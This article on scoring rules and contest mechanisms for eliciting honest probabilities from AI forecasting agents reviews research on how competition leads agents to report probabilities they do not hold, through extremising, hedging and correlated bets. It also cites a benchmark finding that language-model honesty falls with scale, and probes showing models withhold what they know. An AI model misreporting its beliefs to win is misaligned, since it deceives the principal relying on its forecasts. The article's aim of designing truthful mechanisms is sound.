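# Competitive mechanisms for eliciting honest probabilities from AI agents

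## Beliefs, reports and scoring rules

Competitive elicitation mechanisms are rules for collecting probabilities from several forecasters and rewarding each one by how its answers compare with the others'. Much of the theory grew out of work by meteorologists and economists on human forecasters. The forecasters are now often AI agents, which are language models that search for evidence, reason about it and report a probability for an event. The principal, the person or organisation that runs the mechanism and uses the probabilities, wants each agent to report the probability it actually holds, but competition can give the agent a reason to report a different one.

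Suppose a shipping company wants an AI agent to forecast port closures and has four candidates. It asks each the same 200 questions, waits until the outcomes are known, and deploys the candidate with the best record. For each question, the company knows the four reported probabilities and whether the port closed. If a candidate reported 0.9 for a closure that happened, the company cannot tell whether the candidate's own estimate was 0.9, or whether it was 0.7 and the candidate reported a higher number to beat the other three.

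Such agents compete for several rewards besides deployment. These include prize money in forecasting contests, rank on a public leaderboard, and profit in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Another is training reward, the number that determines which of a model's outputs a training algorithm makes more likely. One reward can lead to another. For example, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that recruiters use rankings on the machine-learning contest site Kaggle to decide whom to hire.

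### Belief and report

An agent's belief is the probability it actually assigns to an event, and its report is the probability it submits. The agent is honest when the two agree. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) measures an agent's accuracy as one minus the average squared distance between its beliefs and the true probabilities of the events. Nobody observes those true probabilities, only the outcomes.

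Honesty is separate from accuracy, because an agent can misreport a true belief or sincerely report a false one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests the two separately in language models. It asks each model about a fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes, and also puts the model in a situation that presses it to state a falsehood. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). These results are weak evidence about today's forecasters, since the models date from early 2025 or before and the test concerns plain facts rather than probabilities, but they do show that a principal can't treat a measure of accuracy as a measure of honesty.

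A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events to which it gives 70%, about 70% happen. This is easy to achieve. In the test set of 965 news questions used in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), 28.5% of the questions resolved as "yes", so an agent that answered 28.5% every time would have been perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about any single question. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore ask for sharpness as well, which for yes/no questions means probabilities as close to 0% or 100% as calibration allows. Poor calibration also doesn't prove that a forecaster's beliefs are poorly calibrated, because competitive forecasters who exaggerate can look overconfident even when their beliefs are well calibrated (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007, *Probability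 Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*).

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat whether a language model has beliefs as a question about prediction. They gave each model 16 prompts on 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and guessing the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then fitted a single hidden number to each case and tested how well it predicted answers they had held back. It predicted the most capable models' answers well, and the probability a model stated when asked directly was enough to recover over 90% of that predictive performance. Weaker models were less coherent, and often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt framed the same choice as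 a bet. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that models' decisions in medical diagnosis tasks contained some information about the patient that their stated probabilities didn't, though the discrepancy was small in the strongest models.

It is less clear what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder repeatedly had two models reason about the same case and then give a probability. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which chain of reasoning the model wrote. The belief seems to belong partly to the run and partly to the model, and two copies of one model can honestly disagree.

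A report can also differ from an agent's belief when the agent has no rival. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on a model specialised in forecasting. The probes' confidence was much better calibrated than the confidence the model stated. How far this reveals a hidden belief is open to dispute, because the probes learned from examples labelled right or wrong, and such labels add outside information (Yamin and colleagues raise this objection to supervised probes in general). Still, even a mechanism that removes every motive to misreport may receive reports that don't reflect everything the model has worked out.

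### Proper scoring rules

The principal cannot pay for honesty directly, since it never sees the belief. It can pay by a formula under which the belief is the best thing to report. A scoring rule S(r, x) gives a number for a report r and an outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rule is proper if an agent with belief p can never expect a higher score than the one it expects from reporting r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report expects less. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Two rules recur throughout the literature:

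- Quadratic score: S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)²
- Logarithmic score: S(r, x) = ln r if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) if it does not

(The Brier score, common in forecasting research, is the squared error (r − x)² itself, so lower is better.)

Take an agent with a belief of 0.7 under the quadratic score. If it reports 0.7 it scores 0.91 when the event happens and 0.51 when it does not, and it expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it reports 1 it scores 1 or nothing, and expects 0.70. In general the expected score works out as

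1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

and the report appears only in the last term, a penalty that vanishes when r = p. Going from 0.7 to 1 costs 0.3² = 0.09.

Under the logarithmic score, the same agent expects to score −0.61 if it reports honestly, −0.76 if it reports 0.9, and minus infinity if it reports 1, because it thinks there is a 0.3 chance of being wrong. Trainers usually cap the infinite loss. Turtel and colleagues restricted reports to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the loss to about 6.9 but makes the rule no longer strictly proper for beliefs outside that range.

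Some plausible scoring formulas reward dishonest reports. Suppose the score is 1 − |r − x|, where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.58 if it reports 0.7 and 0.70 if it reports 1. To maximize its expected score, it should round every belief to 0 or 1.

Strictly proper rules all rank the same report best, but they can rank two imperfect reports differently. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and reports of 0.9 and 0.51. On average, 0.51 gets the better quadratic score, but 0.9 gets the better spherical score, which is also strictly proper. The company with four candidates is therefore also deciding what counts as "best" when it chooses a rule.

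It also has to give all four the same questions. An agent that honestly reports a belief p has an expected quadratic score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when p is 0.5 and 0.91 when p is 0.9. A mediocre forecaster of near-certain events will therefore outscore an excellent forecaster of coin flips. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same set of situations.

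### Adding what the agent cannot change

Most mechanisms for eliciting honest reports from competing forecasters use a short lemma. Let T be any amount that the agent's own report cannot affect, though it may depend on the outcome, the rivals' reports or a random draw.

1. An agent that receives S(r, x) + T expects E[S(r, x)] + E[T].
2. E[T] is the same for every r, so the report that maximises the sum is the one that maximises E[S(r, x)], and for a strictly proper rule that report is p.

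The argument holds even when T depends on the event. The agent's best report does not change even if its rivals are better informed or already know the outcome.

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, turned this into a competition by centring each forecaster's payment on the average payment to all the others. For contestant i among n, the relative score is

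S(rᵢ, x) − (sum of the other contestants' scores) / (n − 1)

The subtracted average contains nothing that contestant i reports, so by the lemma honesty remains its best policy. Here are three contestants under the quadratic score:

| Report | Score if the event happens | Relative score | Score if it does not | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | +0.095 | 0.51 | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.215 | 0.19 | −0.485 |
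| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.310 | 0.84 | +0.490 |

The relative scores add up to zero whatever the outcome, so the principal can run the scheme on a fixed budget. If the contestant that reported 0.7 believes 0.7 and takes the other two reports as given, its expected relative score is 0.065. Reporting 1 instead would lower this to −0.025, a drop of 0.09, which is the same drop as when it had no rivals.

AI forecasters have been trained with a version of this score. Turtel and colleagues had their model produce eight forecasts for each question, scored each against the outcome, and subtracted the group's average score, so the model was in effect competing against other samples of itself. That average includes the forecast's own score, which makes the result exactly seven eighths of the relative score, and a constant factor does not change the optimum.

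Multiplying, by contrast, can give an agent a reason to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues consider an agent who receives its quadratic score times a rival's report. If the agent thinks the rival will report 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, it expects to receive nothing unless the event happens, so it should report 1 whatever it believes. A less accurate rival can also distort the agent's report, because the multiplier still gives one outcome more weight than the other. For example, if the rival's report averages 0.8 when the event happens and 0.4 when it does not, an agent with a belief of 0.7 does best to report 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or about 0.82.

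The standard form of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's average score and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the subtraction preserves the honest target but the division can shift it, because the spread of scores may differ between outcomes. For a yes-or-no event with quadratic scores and a large group of reports clustered tightly around an honest 0.7, the paper's formula gives a training target of about 0.84. With more than two outcomes, the shift can also flatten the forecast. In the paper's experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top pick was correct, so a developer who tracked only right and wrong picks would have missed the damage. A related problem occurs in weather forecasting, where "skill scores" divide a forecaster's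 improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. These scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

### What the proof assumes

The lemma assumes that the agent maximises its expected score. An agent competing for a single prize instead wants the highest total score, and can often improve its chances by extremising, which means reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than its belief. For language models, the assumption is doubtful even without a prize. Yamin and colleagues say that assuming a specific utility for a model is a strong assumption and hard to justify, whereas experimenters can at least assume that human subjects like money.

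In training, the algorithm maximises the score, regardless of any goals the model may have. Strict propriety determines where the optimum lies, but not how close a finite amount of training will bring the model to it. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with five strictly proper rules. Average calibration error was 0.043 with the logarithmic score, 0.057 with the quadratic score, and 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on probabilities near one half, compared with 0.110 for the untrained model. The main comparison used a single training run per rule, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but noise is a less likely explanation for the 0.095.

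The proof also assumes that the report does not change the event. This assumption fails if a forecast that the port will close persuades the port authority to close it. Rivals must also be unable to adjust their reports after seeing the agent's, because otherwise the agent could influence the subtracted average.

### Kinds of truthfulness

A truthful mechanism is one in which reporting one's belief is a best strategy, but definitions differ in what they assume about rivals' reports. The most demanding version requires honesty to be best whatever the others do, and Witkowski and colleagues define it to allow any correlation between rivals' reports and the outcome. Frongillo and colleagues instead treat rivals' reports as fixed numbers that give the agent no information about the event. The payment that multiplies a score by a rival's report is truthful under the second definition, since a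 positive constant multiple of a proper score is still proper, but not under the first, because the rival might know something about the event. The relative score is truthful under both.

Truthfulness in Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement. Honesty need only be best for each contestant when all the others are honest, given its beliefs about how the others get their information. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, prove a result of this kind for an idealised contest that awards the prize to whoever comes closest to the true values behind the outcomes. Their model treats the contestants' errors as independent given the truth, which is a strong assumption for agents built on the same language model.

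A mechanism is approximately truthful if every report farther than a stated distance from the agent's belief is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does better whatever the rivals do. With a distance of 0.05, an agent whose belief is 0.7 has no good reason to report anything outside 0.65 to 0.75. Frongillo and colleagues chose this definition over the more usual one, which requires only that an honest agent do almost as well as it could by misreporting. A principal could meet the usual definition by awarding the prize at random 99 times in 100. No contestant would then lose much by reporting honestly or by reporting anything else, so the principal would learn nothing about how far the reports were from the beliefs.

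## How a single prize distorts reported probabilities

Under a relative score, honesty is the best policy for a contestant that wants the highest score it can expect. Most contests reward something else. In a highest-score-wins contest, the organiser adds up each contestant's proper scores over all m questions and gives the whole prize to the contestant i with the largest total:

S(rᵢ₁, x₁) + S(rᵢ₂, x₂) + … + S(rᵢₘ, xₘ)

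In a single-prize contest, the forecaster with the best score wins, and a random draw settles any tie. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most popular way for platforms to pick a winner. Kaggle uses it, and so did the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The shipping company also runs a contest of this kind when it deploys the best of its four candidates.

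If a contestant cares only about the prize, its margin of victory doesn't matter, and neither does its rank if it loses. It will therefore give up some expected score if doing so improves its chance of finishing first.

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two contestants forecast a single event. The first believes its probability is 0.8, and the second believes it is 0.9 and reports honestly. If the first also reports honestly, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a probability of 0.2. If it reports anything above 0.9, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks has a probability of 0.8. Reporting 0.91 therefore quadruples its estimated chance of winning, while lowering its expected quadratic score by only 0.11², or about 0.012. Adding questions doesn't necessarily help, because if everyone reports 0.5 on all the others, their scores on those questions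 are equal and this event still decides the contest.

The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning. Frongillo and colleagues imagine three contestants who report 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for a fair coin landing heads. The contestant at 0.5 is exactly right and has the highest expected quadratic score, 0.75 against 0.59 for each of the others. But the contestant at 0.9 wins if the coin lands heads, and the one at 0.1 wins if it lands tails. By switching to 0 or 1, the best forecaster raises its chance of winning from zero to one half but lowers its expected score to 0.5.

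### Extremising

In both cases the contestant gains by reporting a more extreme probability than it believes. Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled two forecasters predicting a single event, each rewarded with a mix of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They found that a forecaster who wants the bonus should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1.

Exaggeration can help a contestant win because it spreads out the possible scores. Suppose a contestant believes an event has a probability of 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its quadratic score is 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. If it reports 0.95, those scores become 0.998 and 0.098. The exaggerated report has a lower average score but a higher best score, and in a large field only a very high score wins.

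With many rivals, contestants may exaggerate all the way to 0 or 1. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contestants who all hold the same belief. Once there are enough of them, they report only zeros and ones in every equilibrium where each makes a definite report, and in every equilibrium where all draw their reports at random from the same distribution. Suppose ten contestants believe that an event has a probability of 0.7. In one equilibrium, seven report 1 and three report 0. The seven share a 0.7 chance of the prize and the three share a 0.3 chance, so each contestant wins with probability 0.1. Anyone who switched between 0 and 1 would do worse, and anyone who reported 0.7 would never win, because some rival always has a perfect score.

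Lichtendahl and Winkler also show that a decision maker who adjusts properly for the exaggeration can still get well-calibrated probabilities. This requires knowing how strongly each contestant wants to win and what it expects its rivals to report. Adjustment can't recover a contestant's belief once its report reaches 1, since that report might come from a belief of 0.6 or 0.9.

### Hedging

Monroe and colleagues showed that a single prize can reward dishonest reports even when there are many questions. In their counterexample, a contestant who is far ahead protects its lead by hedging, that is, by moving its reports towards its rivals'. This contradicts the statement by Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, that honesty is best in the long run. Many people in the field have likewise assumed that the problem fades as the number of questions grows, because luck averages out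 and the contestant with the highest expected score wins.

The model uses m biased coins. Each coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be p or 1 − p. One contestant, the expert, knows the bias of every coin. The others don't know any of the biases, so they believe each coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads. For simplicity, we can relabel the sides so that every coin lands heads with probability p, where p is below 0.5.

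With the quadratic score, the highest total belongs to the contestant whose list of reports lies closest to the list of outcomes, in ordinary straight-line distance. The outcomes form a corner of an m-dimensional cube. The uninformed contestants sit at the centre of the cube, and the expert's belief lies on the diagonal between the centre and the all-tails corner. If a contestant reports the same number r for every coin and a share f of the coins land heads, its average squared error is

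(r − f)² + f(1 − f)

The second term is the same for everyone, so the contestant whose r is nearest to f wins.

Suppose the probability of heads, p, is 0.3. An expert who honestly reports 0.3 beats rivals who report 0.5 if fewer than 40% of the coins land heads. An expert who reports 0.4 beats them if fewer than 45% land heads, so it wins whenever an honest report would have won, and in some other cases too. With 25 coins and one rival, reporting 0.4 instead of 0.3 raises the expert's chance of winning from about 86% to 96%.

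Monroe and colleagues prove a general version. With enough coins, and if p is far enough from 0.5, reporting the point halfway between the expert's belief and 0.5 beats every nearly honest report, even if the rivals are only approximately honest. For an expert whose beliefs are all 0.1 or 0.9, moving every report 0.2 toward 0.5 beats any set of reports within about 0.04 of the truth. So there is no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest, however many coins there are.

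The expert's gain from hedging shrinks, though. With 100 coins and p at 0.3, an honest expert wins about 98% of the time, and hedging raises that to about 99.9%. A contestant that ignores very small gains might not hedge. But a contestant that cares only about winning loses nothing by hedging, and the principal gets less accurate forecasts from the best forecaster, whose forecasts it wants most.

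Contestants' equilibrium strategies are mostly unknown, but Monroe and colleagues solved the case of two coins and two contestants for values of p between 1/3 and 1/2. If p is 0.4, the expert never reports 0.4 for either coin. It reports 0.5 for both with probability 0.375, and otherwise reports 0.5 for one and an extreme value for the other.

### When two rivals stay close to honest

Monroe and colleagues also found that the contest works fairly well when there are two contestants, each unsure what the other will report and each with roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning.

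When a contestant's lead from all the other questions is uncertain, its chance of winning rises with its score on the remaining question along an S-shaped curve. Near the middle, the curve is almost straight, so each extra bit of score adds about the same chance of winning, and the contestant does best by maximising its expected score. A contestant that is far behind is on the lower part of the curve, which bends upwards, so it gains by increasing the spread of its score. One that is far ahead is on the upper part, which bends downwards, so it gains by reducing the spread.

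Let β be the slope of the straight line that approximates the curve, and ε the largest gap between the two. A report at distance d from the belief lowers the expected quadratic score by d², which lowers the chance of winning by about βd². The bend in the curve can offset at most 2ε of that loss, so the contestant never misreports by more than √(2ε/β).

In the ideal case, where the lead follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, this comes to about 0.58/σ. The theorem applies only when σ is above 4, and at that value the contestant's report stays within about 0.14 of its belief. If the two contestants' reports differ by 0.2 on events that are close to even, σ reaches 4 after about 400 questions. The contestants also have to be very closely matched. After 400 questions, an accuracy advantage of just 0.01 per question gives the better contestant an expected lead of 4 points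 and a winning chance of about 84%, which is already outside the range.

A larger field makes honesty harder to sustain. Each contestant has to beat the best of all the others, so even when all are equally good, each is in effect behind. Monroe and colleagues expect skilled contestants in that position to push their reported probabilities towards 0 or 1. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that contestants don't learn that they are far ahead or far behind.

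Some principals care more about picking the best forecaster than about getting honest probabilities. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, given enough questions, a highest-score-wins contest still selects the best forecaster with high probability in some equilibrium, despite the distorted reports. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if everyone reports honestly, 2 ln(n/δ)/ε² questions are enough to pick, with probability 1 − δ, a contestant whose accuracy is within ε of the best among n contestants. For the shipping company's four candidates, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives 877 questions. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may be enough in practice. The formula also assumes that the events are independent, but port closures often aren't, because one strike or one bad storm season could determine the outcomes of dozens of them.

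### Correlated bets

When many questions depend on one unknown outcome, a contestant can gamble on all of them at once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 US presidential election as an example. Suppose an AI agent in September 2024 has to forecast political and economic events in 2025. An honest agent would estimate each event's probability under each possible winner, then average the two estimates according to how likely each winner is. But to maximise its chance of topping the table, the agent should pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain. It might even pick the less likely candidate if that candidate's victory would make 2025 easier to predict.

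The paper's appendix turns this into a small model. Someone flips a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, a series of N visible coins each land heads with probability 2/3. If it lands tails, the probability is 1/3 for each. One contestant bets on hidden heads and always reports 2/3, another bets on hidden tails and always reports 1/3, and the honest contestant reports 1/2. Their expected logarithmic scores per visible coin are as follows:

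| Report | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest contestant has the best average score but is never the most likely to win. It wins only if the share of visible heads falls between about 41.5% and 58.5%, which happens about 14% of the time with 10 coins and about 4% of the time with 100. Here, more questions make the honest contestant less likely to win, because the gambler who bet correctly builds a larger lead.

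Choosing the top scorer can mislead a principal even if no agent gambles deliberately. Suppose a developer tests many models, some overconfident in one direction and some in the other. The top model will probably be one whose bias matched what happened, and its score will overstate how well it will do next year. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing agents over several separate periods. The date from which the agents forecast also has to change, or the same unknown, such as who wins an election, will affect the results in every period. They were unsure whether the language models of the time gambled deliberately, partly because the models' answers were not consistent enough from one question to the next.

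### Contestants who gamed their reports

Some human winners have described doing this. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won Kaggle's 2017 contest to forecast the US college basketball tournament. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit. He told Kaggle, in an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, that he then searched for the entry with "the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Prizes went to the top five. From 10,000 simulated contests, he estimated that he would have had a 15% chance of a prize with his plain probabilities and had a 25% chance with his optimised submission, though the second figure covers two entries. Luck still mattered a great deal. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports that he beat more than 440 competitors, and that a year later he put his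 chance of finishing in the top three at about 4%.

Another contestant in the basketball contest, adamwlev, similarly writes in *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition* that predictions close to the average of the field hurt a contestant's chance of a top-five place, even when they are the true odds. Kaggle allowed two entries, so he could use one to forecast as well as possible and the other to try to win prize money.

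The blog Astral Codex Ten ran a 2022 forecasting contest with 508 entrants and 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, works on forecasting at Amazon. According to *Who Predicted 2022*, he set out to maximise his probability of winning and looked for outcomes that few others would predict. He thought that other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have given to each in isolation, since "last place was no worse than second". He added that without an invasion he would probably have done much worse than the average entrant. This is the kind of correlated bet that Paleka and colleagues describe.

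The entry form for that contest stated that entrants could gain nothing by giving dishonest predictions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, wrote in the pseudonym field that this was "totally false" and that he was being overconfident on purpose. He wrote that he would have been honest if the organiser had asked for honesty, but the organiser had promised the winner eternal glory.

These accounts show that some skilled contestants respond to the incentive, but not how many. People who gamble are overrepresented among winners, and gamblers whose bets failed rarely give interviews.

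### Why no deterministic contest is strictly truthful

Changing the scoring rule would not remove the problem, because Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest is strictly truthful. A contest is deterministic if the same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner. It is strictly truthful if an honest report gives a contestant a strictly higher chance of winning than any other report, whatever the contestant believes about the events and the other reports.

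The proof is a counting argument:

1. Suppose every rival reports 0.5 on every question. With m yes-or-no questions, there are 2ᵐ possible lists of outcomes.
2. Each report that the remaining contestant could make wins on some set of these lists and loses on the rest. There are 2 to the power 2ᵐ such sets.
3. That number may be enormous, but it is finite, and the contestant has infinitely many possible reports. At least two different reports must therefore win on exactly the same set.
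4. A contestant whose belief equals one of these two reports has the same chance of winning with the other, so honesty is not strictly better.

With one question, a report can win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Because there are only these four possibilities, at least two of any five reports must win in the same cases, which makes them interchangeable.

The theorem rules out a strict preference for honesty, but it doesn't show that contestants will report probabilities far from their beliefs. A contest that always gives the prize to the same contestant is deterministic, and no one can gain by lying in it, though no one has a reason to be honest either. The proof relies on a contestant who is certain of its rivals' reports. If the contestant is unsure of them, a small change in its own report can slightly change its chance of winning. The theorem is therefore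 compatible with the equilibrium result that Srinivasan and colleagues prove for their idealised contest. The other way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to choose the winner by a lottery weighted by score, which makes the contest non-deterministic.

### Averaging the distorted reports

Some distortion might not harm a principal that plans to average the reports. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) studies a contest in which people forecast a quantity and the closest forecast wins. The forecasters all share one piece of information, and each also has a private one. In equilibrium they exaggerate their private information, and the average of their forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest forecasts would be.

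A simple average of honest forecasts gives shared information too much weight. Suppose nine forecasters each see a shared signal and a private signal, all equally reliable and with independent errors. An honest forecaster gives half the weight to each, so the shared signal also gets half the weight in the average. Someone who could see all ten signals would give it one tenth. Contestants who lean on their private signals to stand out move the shared signal's weight in the average down toward one tenth.

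Witkowski and colleagues reply that a principal doesn't have to use a simple average. They write that other methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports. Some of these methods push the average of honest reports towards 0 or 1. The principal can then choose how far to push it, whereas in a contest, how much forecasters exaggerate depends on the prize and the number of rivals.

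Results from the 2022 contest only weakly support this reply. The simple average of all 508 entries did as well as an entrant at the 84th percentile, and one of the more sophisticated methods reached only the 85th. This comparison covers one contest and one such method, and at least some of the entries were deliberately distorted, so it provides little evidence about how the methods would compare on honest reports.

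When contestants are equally informed, each reports 0 or 1, but as the field grows, the share who report 1 approaches the probability they all believe, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The average report in a large field is therefore nearly right. But if 100 contestants with a belief of 0.7 choose between 0 and 1 at random, the average will typically miss by about 0.05, while one honest contestant could report 0.7 exactly. Averaging also doesn't help the shipping company, which will deploy a single candidate and rely on that candidate's own reports.

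## Choosing the winner by a lottery weighted by score

A principal can give contestants in a single-prize contest a reason to report honestly by drawing the winner at random, with each contestant's chance set by the scores. A tiny change in one report then shifts the chances of winning only slightly, whereas in a highest-score-wins contest it can move the whole prize from one contestant to another. Witkowski and colleagues proposed the first such lottery for forecasters in 2018.

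### Winning chances as scores

A contestant that cares only about the prize will submit whichever report gives it the best chance of winning. Honest reporting is therefore its best strategy only if that chance works as a strictly proper score. The contestants' chances must also be nonnegative and add up to one, whatever the contestants report and however the event turns out.

Ordinary scores don't add up to one. If two contestants report 0.8 and 0.9, their quadratic scores total 1.95 if the event happens and 0.55 if it doesn't. Dividing each score by the total fixes this, but a contestant can then gain by misreporting its belief. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a contestant that believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and knows that its only rival will report 1.

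- If the contestant reports 0.5, it scores 0.75 either way. Its chance of winning is 0.75/1.75, or 3/7, if the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores nothing and the contestant is certain to win. Its overall chance is 5/7, or about 0.71.
- If it reports 0.8, its chance is 0.96/1.96 if the event happens, and it is still certain to win if the event doesn't. Its overall chance rises to about 0.74.

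Reports even closer to 1, though not 1 itself, do better still. This happens because the total score differs between the two outcomes, so the same score gives a different chance of winning in each. Multiplying a score by a rival's report distorts incentives for the same reason.

Paying a proper score in money makes honesty optimal only for someone who maximises the expected payment, which a cautious person may not do. A lottery for one prize has the side benefit of avoiding this problem, because it has only two results. Anyone who would rather win than lose wants the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

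### The event lottery

Witkowski and colleagues' mechanism, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), adjusts the scores by subtraction instead of division. With n contestants and a strictly proper score S that always lies between 0 and 1, contestant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × [S(rᵢ, x) − (sum of the other contestants' scores) / (n − 1)]

The part in square brackets is Kilgour and Gerchak's relative score. Each contestant starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how its score compares with the others'. The chances add up to one because the relative scores add up to zero, and no chance is negative because no relative score is below −1. A contestant's report affects only its own score, so reporting honestly is strictly its best strategy, whatever its rivals report or know.

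Take two contestants with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, and suppose the second reports honestly. Under the quadratic score, the first contestant's chances are as follows:

| First contestant's report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Chance it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.485 | 0.585 | 0.505 |
| 0.91 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.485 |

In a highest-score-wins contest, reporting 0.91 would raise this contestant's estimated chance from 0.2 to 0.8. Here it lowers the chance slightly.

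The penalty for misreporting is small, though. A report that differs from the contestant's belief by d lowers the chance of winning by d²/n, where n is the number of contestants. With 100 contestants, a misreport of 0.1 lowers the chance by only 1 in 10,000, so even a minor outside incentive to exaggerate, such as publicity for bold forecasts, could outweigh the penalty.

ELF also favours the better forecaster only slightly. If the true probability in the example is 0.9, the second contestant is exactly right but wins only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that with two contestants and one event, no strictly truthful contest can do better, provided that it meets three conditions. It must treat the contestants alike, its winning chances must vary smoothly with the reports, and it must always give the more accurate contestant the better chance. The proof has three steps:

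1. An earlier theorem about wagering schemes implies that any smooth, strictly truthful contest that treats two contestants alike must be ELF with some proper score.
2. If the contest always favours whoever is more accurate by the principal's chosen score, its own score must be a stretched or shifted version of that one.
3. Stretching the score would separate the contestants more, but the chances have to stay between 0 and 1, and ELF with the quadratic score already uses that whole range.

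A similar argument rules out unbounded scores such as the logarithmic score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 and two contestants report 0 and 0.2. Both reports are 0.1 from the truth, so ELF with the quadratic score gives the contestants the same chance of winning. But the report of 0 has an expected logarithmic score of minus infinity, while the report of 0.2 has a finite one. Every bounded score rates some such pair of reports equally, so no smooth, strictly truthful contest that treats contestants alike can always favour the one with the better expected logarithmic score.

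A principal that prefers the logarithmic score could restrict reports to between 0.001 and 0.999 and rescale the scores to fit between 0 and 1. The rescaling makes the score differences between typical reports small. If the event happens, a report of 0.9 scores about 0.017 higher than a report of 0.8, compared with 0.03 higher under the quadratic score.

### Many events

For a contest with many events, ELF sets each contestant's chance of winning to the average of its chances on the individual events. This is equivalent to picking one event at random and running the lottery on that event alone. Reporting honestly is still the best strategy even if one election will settle half the questions, because only the expected average score matters, and answering the questions as a bet on one election result lowers it.

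But adding more events doesn't make ELF more likely to pick the best forecaster. A contestant's chance of winning can never exceed 2/n, and it reaches that limit only if the contestant is always perfectly right and all its rivals are always completely wrong. With the shipping company's four candidates, the limit is one half. In practice the best candidate's chance would be much lower. If its average quadratic score is 0.05 higher than each of the other three's, it wins about 26% of the time, compared with 25% in a random draw.

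The Independent-Event version of the mechanism, I-ELF, makes better use of many events:

1. Once the outcomes are known, the principal runs a separate ELF lottery for each event and gives the winner one point.
2. The contestant with the most points wins the prize, and a random draw settles ties.

More accurate contestants win more of these lotteries on average. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that I-ELF picks the most accurate contestant approaches 1 as the number of events grows. No contest can achieve this for every pattern of correlated events. For example, if 1,000 questions are bound to resolve the same way, they provide no more information about the contestants than one question would.

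I-ELF is easy to run. Contestants can submit reports at different times, and the principal doesn't have to hide earlier outcomes or reports, as long as it draws the event winners only after all the reports are in. The principal can also rank the contestants by their points.

Honest reporting is strictly the best strategy in I-ELF only under a condition called belief independence. A contestant's beliefs about the outcome and its rivals' reports on one event must be independent of its beliefs about them on every other event. The contestant can then treat each event separately. Raising its chance of winning a point lowers every rival's chance of that point equally, and any single point might decide the contest, so the contestant should maximise its chance of winning each one.

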